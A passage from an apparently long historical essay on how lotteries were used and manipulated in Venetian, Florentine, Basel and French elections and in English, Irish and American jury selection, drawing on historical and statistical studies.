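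In both models, the briber acts only before the first draw. If he could reach the nine electors after round two, he would need to bribe only seven of them, provided he also had enough loyal men to fill the committee of forty. The Venetians knew of this danger. In *Voces, texerae, manus*, the historian Rando reports rules for their other elections that barred electors from outside contact and kept non-voters out of the hall.

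### How many rounds were enough

In Mowbray and Gollmann's model, each additional pair of rounds improves the smaller faction's chances, but by less each time. They conclude that twelve rounds would hardly have differed from ten.

They also simulated elections without fixed factions. Each noble got a random list of ten preferred candidates, and each committee chose the men whose lists were most like its members' own. They then ran the election 10,000 times with the same lists, so that only the lotteries varied. In each of three such experiments, one candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 times, despite starting with only a small lead. Going from six rounds to eight strengthened the favourites considerably, but going to ten or twelve made little further difference.

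They then designed a seven-round version. A lottery picks nine electors, who elect a committee of 45. These two steps happen three times, and then the last committee elects the doge. Whatever a faction's size, its chance of winning is within a tenth of a percentage point of its chance under the original procedure.

If seven rounds would have been enough, the other three need a different explanation. Mowbray and Gollmann suggest "security theatre", a display that makes people feel safe without making them safer. On this view, the nobles went through a long ritual together to show each other that they took the choice seriously and would accept the winner. The ritual may also have reassured foreign merchants that Venice was stable. This is a guess about motives, and Mowbray and Gollmann mention others, including a Venetian taste for elaborate things.

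### Rigging the draw and the final vote

Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to attack the election was through the person who drew the balls. By their account, a noble appointed for the purpose drew them until 1328, when Venice gave the job to a boy, the *balotino*. On election day the youngest member of the inner council prayed in St Mark's Basilica and chose the first boy he saw afterwards. Rando, however, dates the use of a boy in the doge's election to 1268.

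Everyone knew where and when the councillor would finish praying, so a faction could have trained a boy to favour it and sent him there. Mowbray and Gollmann raise this possibility but cite no case of it. They suggest that several nobles should have chosen the place together at the last minute and that others should have been able to object to a boy who seemed biased.

Boys also drew the balls in Venice's other elections. Rando explains that jurists considered a child too young to be capable of deceit. By the fifteenth century, however, the Venetians had come to think that a boy who did not understand his responsibility was easy to corrupt. After many scandals, they replaced the boys with older youths.

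The 41 electors chose the doge without another lottery, so an organised group among them could still manipulate the final vote. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, got 17 votes in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth. People claimed that his supporters had voted for a man nobody wanted, which pushed other electors towards Foscari, and then suddenly switched to him. The trick probably depended on electors having to consider candidates one at a time. Venice later had them vote on all the candidates at once, which made such tactics pointless. Foscari was doge for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

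### Who became doge

The procedure produced 75 doges, who shared only 44 surnames. Mowbray and Gollmann found that 70 of the 75 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. More than a third came from 13 of the 24 families traditionally said to have founded the city.

In 1297 the nobles restricted entry to the council. According to *Il patriziato veneziano tra eredità repubblicana e modelli monarchici* (Raines, 2023), a man now had to show that his father had sat there for at least four years before that date, and membership later became hereditary for legitimate sons. Venice made a few exceptions, such as the thirty families it admitted around 1380 for their help in a war against Genoa. The lotteries could draw only from this pool, however fair they were. They may have kept one noble family from capturing the office of doge, but the office remained closed to anyone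 outside the nobility.

After 1268, a doge rarely came from the same family as his predecessor. This happened only twice in 75 elections, both times with brothers. Before 1268, it had happened with seven of the 43 doges, six of them sons who followed their fathers. The lot probably explains little of this change. Venice had stopped doges from naming a co-ruler, who in effect became the heir, in the middle of the eleventh century, and no doge between then and 1268 came from his predecessor's family.

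The nobles had other ways to limit a doge. They preferred old men, who would not reign for long. Peter Burke, reviewing Robert Finlay's *Politics in Renaissance Venice* (1980) in the London Review of Books, notes that doges elected between 1400 and 1600 were 72 on average. In 1618 a candidate of 63, considered too young, stooped for weeks before the election to look older. The average reign fell from about eleven years before 1268 to about seven afterwards. The nobles also stripped the doge of most of his power, until he was little more than the first among equals, and made him pay state expenses with his own money. The office was therefore worth less to a briber than its splendour suggested, which is another possible reason the elections went smoothly.

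### Vote-selling in the Great Council

Venice had a reputation for honest government, which its own writers promoted. Gasparo Contarini, a Venetian noble and cardinal, praised the combination of lot and vote in a sixteenth-century treatise that readers across Europe admired.

The Great Council filled hundreds of ordinary offices by a shorter version of the same method. In the 1350 version, as Rando describes it, two lotteries chose electors, who formed two to four committees of nine. Each committee drew lots to decide the order in which its members could propose names, and a candidate needed the support of two thirds of the committee. The committees' candidates then competed in a secret vote of the whole council.

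Donald Queller's archival research for *The Venetian Patriciate* (1986) found plenty of corruption in these elections. Nobles often sold their votes to office-seekers, and some joined a second queue to vote twice. Finlay relied heavily on the diary of Marin Sanudo, a noble who recorded the city's politics from 1496 to 1533. Sanudo describes a group of poor nobles nicknamed the "Switzers" because they sold their votes as readily as Swiss mercenaries sold their services. In the council chamber, their leaders tipped their hats to show support for a candidate and tugged their beards to show opposition.

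These abuses occurred where the lot offered no protection. The lotteries chose only the electors who made the nominations, while the whole council made the final decision. Its members were known and met nearly every week, so a rich man had plenty of time to cultivate them. Nobles gathered every day on the square outside St Mark's, where powerful nobles courted the votes of poor ones, a practice known as *broglio*. The nominating committees were not immune either. Rando reports that men who drew the valuable right to propose the first name sometimes traded it.

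Historians disagree about how much this evidence damages Venice's reputation. Felix Gilbert, reviewing Queller's book in *The New York Review of Books* in 1987, pointed out that a long list of punishments may also show that the council cared about its rules and kept enforcing them. Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016), in *Constraining Elites*, similarly argue that complicated elections, term limits and oaths held the nobles in check because they had reason to monitor each other. But enforcement seems to have been patchy. Magnus Ressel (2023), reviewing Maud Harivel's book on Venetian elections from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, notes that few prosecutions for electoral fraud are recorded. He takes this as a sign of reluctance to investigate, although many records have been lost.

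Finlay saw *broglio* as the core of Venetian politics, a form of deal-making that mostly kept the nobles from forming hostile parties. Harivel says the tolerated kind, *broglio onesto* or "honest *broglio*", helped the system run smoothly. It was used partly to keep unsuitable men, or men without enough money, out of important posts. Families also agreed to share certain offices among themselves. These agreements were not strictly legal, but they gave poorer nobles a steady income and made the elections less uncertain. Harivel finds that the most powerful families still never gained complete control of the results.

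Nobles could also get an office without an election. The councils could grant exceptions to the rules, known as *gratie*, and a noble who could get a petition through the councils could reward his friends with jobs. Young nobles often began their careers in one of Venice's 120 to 130 posts for crossbowmen. In 1501 the Great Council found that only about thirty of these posts were still open to election, because the rest had been given out as favours.

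## Florence: how the Medici captured a lottery

In Florence, a commission voted on which citizens were fit for office, and officeholders were then drawn by lot from bags containing the approved names. Venice used the opposite order, drawing lots to choose the people who would vote for its doge. Florence adopted its system in 1328 and used it, with interruptions, for two centuries. From 1434 to 1494 the Medici dominated the government without abolishing the lottery, mainly by controlling which names went into the bags.

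### The bags

The lottery filled the city's three highest offices. The Signoria, which governed Florence, consisted of eight priors and a standard-bearer of justice, who served for two months. Two councils advised the Signoria. The twelve Good Men served for three months, and the sixteen standard-bearers of the militia companies served for four. Florence therefore had to fill 150 places a year.

About every five years the city held a scrutiny, a vote on who was eligible for office. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes how neighbourhoods and guilds submitted lists of names, and a commission accepted or rejected each name by majority vote. The commission consisted of the 37 men then in office and 80 citizens they had selected. So even before the Medici, the people in power had a good deal of say over who could succeed them.

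The city guarded the results of the vote. According to a chronicler cited by Tanzini (2019) in *Langages et pratiques du tirage au sort dans la vie publique*, six friars from outside Florence opened the ballot boxes in a place closed to the voters. The approved names went into separate bags for each office, district and group of guilds (major or minor). The bags were kept at the church of Santa Croce in a cupboard that took three keys to open. The head of the Franciscans there, the prior of a Cistercian monastery and the captain of the people, a city magistrate, each held one key.

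When a term was ending, officials took the bags to the palace of the Signoria, where a notary drew names in front of the outgoing government. He set aside anyone who had died, left the city, fallen behind with his taxes or not reached the minimum age. After his term, a man had to wait twelve months to hold the same office again and four months to hold another of the three, and his relatives had to wait eight months. The notary kept drawing until he found someone who could serve. Florentines called a man "seen" if his name came out of the bag, and "seated" if he took office.

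Tanzini argues that chance had almost disappeared from this system. Once a man had passed the scrutiny and his name was in a bag, he had only to wait his turn, unless he died, moved away or stopped paying his taxes. The lottery decided only when he would govern. The chronicler Giovanni Villani, writing around 1340, thought the new method had given the city peace. Leonardo Bruni complained that it removed the incentive to behave well. He also objected that people take less care over filling many offices in the distant future than over one they have to fill now.

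The ruling group had ways to influence the bags long before the Medici took over. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, the group could postpone a scrutiny when the existing bags suited it. From about 1387 it also drew half of the priors from the major guilds from a small bag, the *borsellino*, which held only the names of men the government trusted. The historian John Najemy, in *Corporatism and Consensus in Florentine Electoral Politics* (1982), describes the republicanism of this period as both elitist and broadly based. Thousands of citizens could hope for office, but the leading families could favour people they trusted.

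### Two draws, a year apart

In the 1420s Florence went to war with Milan and then with the nearby city of Lucca. Taxes and forced loans could not cover the cost, so the city began borrowing heavily from rich volunteers. Between 1430 and 1432 Cosimo de' Medici, whose bank had branches across Europe, lent it 155,887 florins. The next largest lender, an ally of his, lent 58,524. Cosimo and his son provided more than a quarter of the voluntary loans, and the Medici faction as a whole about half.

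The older ruling families, led by the Albizzi, saw Cosimo as a threat. In September 1433 the lottery produced a Signoria that included men close to the Albizzi, and the Signoria banished him. *The Medici's Quiet Coup* (Belloc, Galbiati and Drago, 2024) traces the decision to an allegation that he had tried to manipulate the selection of the government. His opponents also accused him of favouring the war with Lucca and making large profits from his loans. Cosimo told the Signoria to ask its soldiers how often he had paid them with his own money.

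A Signoria lasted only two months, so the Albizzi faced five more draws in the following year. They may not have left all of these to chance. Brown University notes that the journal of draws omits the new Signoria of October 1433, possibly because someone appointed its members by hand. But the draw of August 1434 produced a Signoria that included friends of the Medici. It took office on 1 September and summoned an assembly of citizens, which approved a special commission with wide powers (a *balia*). The commission recalled Cosimo on 29 September, then exiled Rinaldo degli Albizzi and some of his followers.

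Neither faction could make its victory last while the lottery remained unpredictable. After Cosimo returned, the city held a new scrutiny and filled new bags with names. The journal also omits the Signoria of October 1434.

### Filling the bags by hand

Officials called *accoppiatori* put the approved names into the bags. They were central to the complex controls that the Medici gradually built up, which Nicolai Rubinstein traces in *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966). Before 1434 the *accoppiatori* only carried out the scrutiny commission's decisions, and the friars kept the bags. Under the Medici, a *balia* named by the men in office took over the scrutiny, and the *accoppiatori* gained wide discretion over whose names went into the bags for the Signoria. They also kept those bags themselves and brought them out for each draw. For the two advisory councils, which mattered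 less, the *accoppiatori* still had to follow the scrutiny's decisions.

In some years the *accoppiatori* put so few names in the bag that they were in effect appointing the government, although a notary still drew the slips. Florentines called this election *a mano*, "by hand".

They did not need to go that far to gain control. Suppose 30 per cent of the approved citizens support the Medici, and ignore the separate bags for districts and guilds. By the committee formula in the first section, a fair draw of nine men gives Medici supporters a majority about 10 per cent of the time. If the *accoppiatori* leave out enough opponents to raise that share to 90 per cent, supporters win a majority in 99.9 per cent of draws, though the draw itself is still honest and looks the same to an onlooker.

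The *accoppiatori* could also add names that had no effect on the result. Under the Medici, notaries drew many more men who were too young to serve. Belloc and colleagues, following Rubinstein, explain that the regime included these men to signal that they might join the elite later. A family gained some prestige when the notary read out a son's name, even though the notary then had to set it aside and draw again. A full bag could therefore contain few men who were able to take office.

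Cosimo rarely held office himself, and the formal powers of the Signoria survived. This eventually hurt his family. In 1494, after his great-grandson Piero made concessions during a French invasion, the Signoria and its councils turned against him, and he had no office from which to resist them. The new republic suspended the lottery in 1495 and had a Great Council of more than 3,000 citizens choose officials through electors. When the Medici returned in 1512, they brought the lottery back under their own control. Their supporters did not abolish the Signoria until 1532.

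### Did the bags favour certain surnames?

To measure the Medici's capture of the lottery, Belloc and colleagues used records of draws from *Florentine Renaissance Resources*, a database by Herlihy, Litchfield and Molho. Between 1393 and 1479, notaries drew 34,546 names to fill 10,375 terms in the three offices. The names belonged to 5,857 men from 748 families. The researchers matched the names to earlier work on which leading families supported Cosimo, opposed him or were divided in 1426.

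They then tested whether a man's surname predicted how often a notary drew him. For each family in office, they compared the average number of draws per man with the average for everyone else, and checked whether the gap was larger than chance would usually produce. They did this separately for 1393–1426, 1427–1456 and 1457–1479.

In the first period, few families stood out as being drawn unusually often or unusually rarely. Of those with a known allegiance, notaries drew three unusually often, one from the Medici faction and two from its opponents, and drew one from the Medici faction unusually rarely. From 1427 on, many more families stood out, and all those with a known allegiance that were drawn unusually often belonged to the Medici faction. After 1457, all those with a known allegiance that were drawn unusually rarely were opponents.

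With about 400 families, a test at the usual 5 per cent level should flag around twenty by chance, so the number of outliers is weaker evidence than their pattern by faction. The test also can't distinguish a rigged draw from a skewed bag, since both would raise a family's count. The second period starts seven years before Cosimo's return, so it mixes the last years of the old system with the first decades of the new one.

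### More families, less freedom

Judged by how widely office was spread among families, however, Florence appeared to become slightly more open under the Medici. The number of families that held at least one term rose from 387 in the first period to 437 in the second and about 445 in the third. The largest share held by any one family fell from 1.57 per cent, held by the Ridolfi, to 1.22 and then 1.06 per cent.

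The newcomers help explain how the Medici kept control. Between 1427 and 1456, 145 families that had held none of these offices since 1393 filled about a fifth of the terms. They were richer on average than the families already in government. In 1427 the city assessed every household's wealth to share out forced loans, and many people who now paid more wanted a say in how Florence was run. One citizen complained in 1431 that taxes were now fair but the distribution of offices was not.

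The Medici let such families into office. This won the Medici supporters and helped maintain tax revenue, while their known opponents lost places. A family that owed its first seat to the men who filled the bags could also lose its seat through them, so admitting more families did not make the government more independent.

### What a term in office was worth

These offices paid little or nothing, so Belloc and colleagues looked for indirect gains. They used the tax assessments of 1427, 1457 and 1480 to rank men by the value of their real estate, and compared each man's rank with the number of terms he had served in the preceding period. They allowed for his neighbourhood, the type of bag and the office he usually held.

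| Terms held in | Wealth measured in | Percentile ranks per extra term | Estimate using the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1393–1426 | 1427 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1427–1456 | 1457 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1457–1479 | 1480 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The third column shows that men who held more terms were richer, but office may not be the reason. A man who managed his affairs well might get rich and also hold more terms, because he paid his taxes on time and the notary seldom had to set him aside. The researchers tried to remove such differences with a method called instrumental variables. The notary drew names at random, and men he drew more often served more often. If office made men rich, those drawn more often should have ended up richer.

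For the period before the Medici, each extra draw went with 0.27 extra terms but only 0.018 percentile ranks of wealth. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of a term:

$$\frac{0.018}{0.27}\approx 0.07$$

This is close to zero, and Belloc and colleagues conclude that office brought no financial return under the old system. But the estimate, based on 484 men, is very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 2.4 ranks per term to a gain of about 2.5, so office may have brought a modest profit before the Medici.

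The same calculation does not isolate the effect of office in the later periods, because the draws were no longer a matter of luck. If the *accoppiatori* put a friend's name into the bags, he was more likely to be drawn, but he might also get rich from a contract, a marriage or a loan that the same friendship had brought him. The later figures in the last column therefore combine the effects of office and friendship.

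Belloc and colleagues checked whether the men who served under the Medici were already rich. For 200 men whose wealth they could trace back to 1427, accounting for that earlier wealth barely changed the link between office and wealth in 1457. For 280 men whose wealth they knew in both 1457 and 1480, it reduced the link in 1480 by a third, from 3.5 ranks per term to 2.3. Earlier wealth explains only part of the later pattern. Longer service doesn't explain the rest, since terms became shorter, if anything.

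### Interest on loans to the city

Holding office could be profitable if the city gave its governors and their friends better terms on the money they lent it. Belloc and colleagues found 159 voluntary loans to Florence from 1427–28, 1431–32 and 1440–41 whose lenders they could assign to a faction. The yearly interest ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. Usury laws capped rates well below 50 per cent, so officials disguised the interest as a gain on foreign exchange. They recorded a loan of florins as if it had been made in another currency, then recorded a rise in that currency's value when the city repaid the loan.

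Before 1434, Medici supporters and other lenders received about the same interest rate. In 1440–41, supporters received around five percentage points more. Families that had held more terms in office also earned more interest in 1440–41, but not before 1434.

This is the most direct sign of profiteering, but it is based on only 28 lenders from 21 families. Medici supporters were also making much larger loans by then, averaging 2,903 florins compared with 696 for the others. A city short of cash might have paid higher interest on large loans even without favouritism. The researchers estimate that the extra interest in 1441 equalled only about 0.7 per cent of a year's forced loans.

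Their estimate of all the money diverted is much larger and much less certain. In 1457 an extra term went with about 17 per cent more total wealth. They multiplied this by the 150 terms a year and by the 4,785 florins that they give as average wealth in 1427. They then assumed that a third of the result came from exploiting office:

$$150\times 4{,}785\times 0.17\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 40{,}700\text{ florins a year}$$

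In their introduction, Belloc and colleagues estimate that between 2.75 and 10.6 per cent of direct taxes was diverted. Their worked calculation gives 5.8 to 22.6 per cent of forced loans, and they do not reconcile the two ranges. Each range is wide because revenue rose and fell with the wars. They call the one-third share conservative but have no direct evidence for it. If the true share were a sixth, the total would halve. The 17 per cent figure is also a correlation from the period when the draws were no longer random.

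### How an observer could have noticed

Florence kept a journal of the names that notaries drew, so someone with access to it could have compared the results with what a fair lottery would produce. The Signoria had 54 places a year, so a faction that made up 30 per cent of the approved citizens should have won about 16 of them. Leaving aside the separate bags and the bars on relatives, it would win 24 or more in fewer than one year in fifty.

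This check works only if the observer compares the winners with everyone who passed the scrutiny. Comparing them with the names in the bags would not expose the skewing, because the notary may have drawn fairly from bags that the *accoppiatori* had already skewed. But citizens were not allowed to know what the bags contained. This secrecy prevented bribers from learning who would govern next, and it also hid who had been left out.

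An observer could also have counted how many names the notary drew, including those he set aside, for each place he filled. For the *borsellino* this number was unusually low, since nobody would bother to hand-pick men who could not serve. Under the Medici, notaries also set aside far fewer men for being dead, because the regime had replaced the old bags, and far more for being under age. Either change could have an innocent explanation, but together they would have been a reason to ask who was filling the bags.

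One warning sign was detectable without statistics. Before 1434, the *accoppiatori*, the officials who chose the names for the Signoria, had to hand the bags over to the friars, but afterwards they kept the bags themselves.

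## Basel: a lottery added to fight vote-buying

Basel, a Protestant city-state in the Swiss Confederacy, added chance to its elections in three steps (1688, 1718 and 1740) because candidates were buying votes. Unlike Florence, where a man whose name was in the bag only had to wait for it to be drawn, Basel held a separate election for each vacancy. From 1718, a draw decided which of the finalists got the post.

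Guild members governed Basel through three councils. The great council had 282 members and met only occasionally. The small council, with 64, ran daily business, and the secret council, with 13, was in effect the government. The two smaller councils each drew their members from the next larger one. Councillors usually served for life, and when one died, the others mostly chose his successor by open majority vote. A candidate therefore knew whom to bribe and could see how they voted, and winning usually gave him the seat for life.

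*Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost, 2025) documents the complaints that followed. By 1666 the Burckhardt family held three of the four most important posts in Basel. In 1693 the critic Jacob Henric-Petri wrote that not even the most capable man could enter the council "without gifts and presents". In Zurich, which had a similar constitution and troubles, the council scribe claimed in 1713 that a seat cost 1,000 to 1,500 pounds in bribes.

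### From excluded voters to a final draw

In 1688 the small council introduced the *Ballotage*. Councillors now voted in secret, and before each election a lottery excluded a third of them. A briber could no longer be sure that the men he paid would have a vote.

A candidate could still make victory likely by bribing a few more councillors. Suppose there are 60 councillors, and everyone he hasn't bribed votes against him. Before the reform, 31 bribes guaranteed victory. If the lottery excludes 20 councillors, he needs 21 of the remaining 40 votes. With 31 bribes, he gets them only 54 per cent of the time, but with 36 his chances rise to almost 98 per cent.

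Basel's politicians reacted in much this way. Geweke and Rost report that they bribed more people and watched more closely how those people voted. The secret ballot gave little protection in a small city where councillors depended on each other for business and favours.

An uprising in 1691 failed to break the leading families' hold, but it forced the small council to give the great council the power to make laws. In 1714 a group of priests petitioned the great council to make the final choice between candidates by lottery. The council agreed in 1718, after irregularities in the election of two civil servants became public.

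Under the new rules, a lottery excluded between half and two thirds of the voters. The rest drew numbered ballots that divided them into three groups, and each group elected one candidate. A final draw picked the winner from these three candidates, called the *Ternarium*. In 1740 the city doubled the number of groups and finalists to six, and it kept this version, the *Senarium*, until the French invaded in 1798.

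### What a bought vote was worth

The final draw made bribes less valuable even when they worked. Suppose a seat is worth 1,200 pounds to a candidate and each vote costs 20 pounds. Under the rules of 1688, he could spend 720 pounds on 36 votes and be almost certain of the seat. Under the rules of 1718, the same votes would get him at most a place on the shortlist, with a one in three chance of the seat. That chance is worth 400 pounds, so he would lose money on average. With six finalists, a place would be worth only 200 pounds.

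A family with several candidates could do better. Suppose it has bribed 36 of the 60 councillors and told them which relative to support in each group, and 27 councillors remain after the exclusions, in three groups of nine. The family then has a 75 per cent chance of controlling any one group, so on average it fills three quarters of the shortlist and wins the seat 75 per cent of the time. With six groups of five, its chance is still 69 per cent. The draw was therefore a much stronger deterrent to a man buying a seat for himself than to a family that could field six acceptable candidates and didn't mind which of them won.

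The draw also meant that the candidate with the most support often lost. *The rationality of qualified lotteries* (Frey, Osterloh and Rost, 2023) defends this kind of mixed system, arguing that deliberately adding uncertainty can improve decisions by increasing diversity and reducing bias.

### Basel and Zurich compared

Geweke and Rost tested the lotteries' effects by comparing Basel with Zurich, which discussed a lottery after its own uprising in 1713 but rejected it. They collected records of 1,202 politicians from the two cities between 1666 and 1794, along with figures on trade taxes and public works.

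Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two cities:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{Basel}_{\text{after}}-\text{Basel}_{\text{before}})-(\text{Zurich}_{\text{after}}-\text{Zurich}_{\text{before}})$$

If trade per person rose by 30 per cent in Basel and by 10 per cent in Zurich, for example, the lottery's estimated effect would be the difference, 20 percentage points. Subtracting Zurich's change removes anything that affected both cities equally, such as a Europe-wide boom. The estimate is valid only if trade per person would have grown at the same rate in both cities without the reform.

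The researchers measured how far a few families dominated a council by squaring each family's percentage of the seats and adding up the results. They counted people with the same surname as one family. If thirteen families each held one seat on the secret council, this index would be 769. If one family held four seats and nine others held one each, it would be 1,479.

Geweke and Rost also compared the shares of merchants and rentiers on the secret council. They count officers, lawyers and doctors as rentiers, along with people who lived off property and investments. The differences are statistically significant unless marked otherwise in the table.

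| Basel relative to Zurich | Three finalists, from 1718 | Six finalists, from 1740 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of seats, secret council | Lower | Lower | Only 13 seats in Basel, held for life |
| Concentration of seats, small council | Lower from about 1728 | Lower | A weaker gap had already opened before 1718 |
| Merchants on the secret council | More | More | Zurich restricted merchants in 1713 |
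| Rentiers on the secret council | Fewer | Fewer | Same as for merchants |
| Trade tax revenue per person | Higher | Higher | Most of the growth came after 1740 |
| Infrastructure spending per person | No significant difference | Higher | Already rising before 1718, and not significant in every test |

Geweke and Rost think the lottery weakened the rentier families, so merchants came to power and promoted trade. Basel's official documents fit this account, since they record more trade treaties and public investments per decade after 1718 than before. No comparable collection of documents exists for Zurich.

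The lottery may also have changed who wanted to be in politics, since fewer men pursued a career in the city's administration once it depended on luck. Merchants gained from this. Their share of the small council barely grew, but they rose from there to the secret council more often than before, while craftsmen's chances of reaching the top did not improve. In 1752 Isaak Iselin recorded in his Paris diary Colonel Isaak Burckhardt's complaint that honest men and scholars had no advantage over "all those miserable merchants who are our Kings".

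### Was it the lottery?

Geweke and Rost have yearly figures for more than a century, but they compare only one city that adopted a lottery with one that did not. Their main results mostly remain significant under statistical methods designed for very few groups. Those methods cannot rule out that some other change affected only Basel after 1718.

Basel and Zurich differed in more than the lottery. In 1713 Zurich banned members of its small council from actively running a trading business, which may have kept merchants out of politics. Geweke and Rost use the ban to explain why Basel already seemed to have relatively more merchants before 1718, but it could also account for part of the later gap. Basel admitted 1,643 new citizens between 1696 and 1798, while Zurich admitted two in the whole eighteenth century. New families could have helped spread Basel's council seats more widely even without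 a lottery.

The conditions that led Basel to adopt the lottery may also have affected its later politics. Basel's clergy supported the lottery, whereas Zurich's clergy backed the government, and Basel's great council had gained new powers in 1691. A great council strong enough to impose a lottery might have curbed the leading families in other ways.

Trade might have grown first, and richer merchants might then have bought or argued their way into government. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the lotteries had started 20 or 30 years earlier. The apparent effects became smaller, vanished or turned negative, which suggests that Basel's trade was not already pulling ahead before the reforms.

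None of these figures measures bribery. The fall in concentration is better evidence against capture than against bribery, because a draw among finalists can spread seats across more families even if every finalist paid for his place on the shortlist. Doehne and Rost (2026) come closer to measuring favouritism in *Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest in the appointment of individuals*. They studied 22,017 male citizens of Basel and asked whether being born into the leading families, marrying into them or having close ties to them helped a man get his first political office. As the citizen body grew, these connections became better predictors of who was appointed, but under the lottery they lost their importance. If the leading families had filled the shortlists with their own relatives, the draw could not have had this effect.

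The evidence about bribery itself comes from what people said at the time. Peter Ochs, a Basel politician of the 1790s, called the lottery "a dam against obvious bribery". The mathematician Johann Bernoulli described the joy of "all honest people" at the reform, but he wrote in March 1718, too early to know whether it worked. Chollet and Fontaine (2017), introducing a set of studies of other Swiss and European lotteries in *Expériences du tirage au sort en Suisse et en Europe*, warn that historians have sometimes overestimated the role of lotteries in fighting corruption. They find that lotteries helped to keep the peace everywhere they were used.

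Geweke and Rost also suggest that the lottery calmed Basel's elite. The city had no major uprising after 1691, while Zurich had revolts in 1713 and 1777. But the 1713 revolt came before Basel introduced its final draw in 1718, so only one revolt supports the comparison after that date.

### French committees chosen through random groups

The French Chamber of Deputies, by contrast, drew lots before voting. Under the Third Republic, which began in 1870, a yearly draw divided its roughly 580 members into eleven groups called *bureaux*. Each group met briefly, elected three members to the budget committee and dissolved. The committee of 33 could amend the government's budget and rivalled the cabinet in influence. Revolutionary assemblies had first used such groups a century earlier, partly to prevent cliques from forming.

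In *Bridging the Gap* (2019), Cirone and Van Coppenolle compare the committee's members with the rest of the chamber. Landowners and owners of capital, such as factories, made up between 10 and 30 per cent of deputies but on average less than 10 per cent of the committee. Younger deputies and middle-class professionals, such as lawyers and doctors, were better represented. This doesn't prove that the lottery held back the rich, since the chamber might have chosen the same people in an ordinary vote.

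A 1910 rule change offers a better test. Deputies voted 300 to 196 against an attempt to save the *bureaux*, and parties began to fill the committee from their own lists, in proportion to their size. Landowners and owners of capital then became more likely to get a seat. For deputies who had recently switched parties, the odds of selection fell by about 54 per cent relative to those of loyal deputies, although the margin of error runs from 6 to 78 per cent. The parties seem to have used committee seats to reward loyalty, which random groups had made difficult.

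The comparison covers only one parliamentary term before the change and one after it, and it measures influence over appointments, not bribes. The seats were useful to a deputy. In *Cabinets, Committees, and Careers*, Cirone and Van Coppenolle used the random yearly draw to isolate the effect of serving on the committee, and found that members became more active in proposing budget legislation.

Random groups did little to stop a united majority from taking most of the seats, because each group was large enough to resemble the whole chamber. Suppose 40 per cent of deputies belong to one disciplined bloc and the other 60 per cent vote together against it. In a random group of 53, the bloc has only about a 6 per cent chance of a majority, so it can expect to win about two of the committee's 33 seats. The socialist leader Jean Jaurès wanted the seats shared out by party so that minorities would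 be fairly represented. Socialists and conservatives, whose parties were small but well organised, mostly supported the change. The looser centrist groups, which had done well under the *bureaux*, were less inclined to support it.

Dutch deputies had a different complaint about a similar system. In debates on reform, they asked for more representative committees so that members could develop expertise. Zubek and van der Togt, in *Committees, Lotteries and Institutional Reform*, studied the Dutch lower house between 1868 and 1888 and found that committees appointed through lotteries tended not to reflect the political views of the whole chamber. Using the history of more than 400 government bills, they argue that this made it harder for committees to specialise.

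## Juries: drawing names from a box

Athens drew its jurors by lot, but in England the sheriff of each county chose them, and litigants could pay him to choose their friends. Sheriffs and their officers could also sell exemptions from jury service. In the *Juries Act 1584*, Parliament complained that officials took rewards to leave the most capable landowners at home and summoned poorer and simpler men who were least able to understand the cases.

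In 1730 Parliament required juries in civil cases to be chosen by lot. The sheriff still summoned a panel of 48 to 72 men for the assizes, the periodic sittings of royal judges in each county. But when a case came to trial, someone drew the names of the twelve jurors from a box in open court.

Ireland adopted a very similar procedure in 1755 with *An Act for better regulating Juries*, whose preamble cites "many evil practices" in corrupting jurors. The sheriff gave the judge's clerk the names on pieces of parchment or paper of equal size. The clerk had these rolled up the same way and put in "a box or glass". An "indifferent person", meaning someone with no stake in the case, then drew them one at a time until twelve men had appeared and survived any challenge.

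The sheriff still controlled the pool. Suppose a litigant had paid him to put 30 friends on a panel of 60. The draw would produce a jury made up entirely of friends only about once in 16,000 trials. A sheriff who filled the whole panel with the litigant's friends could still guarantee a friendly jury, but under the Irish act the same panel tried every civil case at those assizes, so he would have packed the juries in all the other cases too. The act also let both sides see the names and addresses on the panel in advance so that they could prepare challenges, which gave a briber time to visit the potential jurors.

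England added a form of rotation. Under the *Juries Act 1730*, sheriffs in most counties could not summon anyone who had served in the previous two years. The period was four years in Yorkshire and one year in tiny Rutland.

### The "master-packer"

Special juries heard difficult civil cases and many of the government's prosecutions for libel. For these, a court official called the master of the Crown Office picked 48 names from a list of qualified men instead of drawing them from the box. Each side struck out twelve, and the jury came from the remaining 24.

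The philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked this arrangement in *The Elements of the Art of Packing, as Applied to Special Juries*, which was printed in 1810 but did not go on sale until 1821. He called the official the "master-packer". Striking out names gave a defendant little protection if the master had chosen all 48 to suit the government. Special jurors also earned a guinea a case, and people said the regulars were in the "guinea trade". A juror who wanted to be picked again had a reason to please the official, so the government could get a compliant jury without bribing anyone over a particular verdict.

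The politician Joseph Hume took up the complaint in the House of Commons in 1823. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that the master openly claimed a right to nominate the jury. A judge had remarked that if selecting meant packing, the master had a right to pack. Two years later Parliament extended the lottery to special juries, so the master had to draw the 48 names instead of choosing them. Corruption continued in other parts of the process. In nineteenth-century Gloucestershire, some court clerks and summoning officers used their positions to supplement their incomes.

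### From "key men" to random selection

American courts inherited the practice of drawing jurors' names from a box, but officials often chose which names went into it. Until 1968, many federal courts relied on "key men", prominent local people whom court officials asked to suggest jurors of good character. They tended to suggest people like themselves. The Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968 replaced their suggestions with random selection, mainly from lists of voters, and gave litigants a right to federal juries drawn "from a fair cross section of the community". Congress was more worried about the exclusion of Black and poor citizens than about bribery.

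The act did not bind the states. In Texas, commissioners could hand-pick grand jurors, who decide whether to bring criminal charges, until 2015. Critics called the system "pick-a-pal". The US Supreme Court examined its results in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). Mexican Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the population of Hidalgo County, but only 339 of the 870 people it had summoned as grand jurors over eleven years. A random draw from the population would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of

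$$\sqrt{870\times 0.791\times 0.209}\approx 12$$

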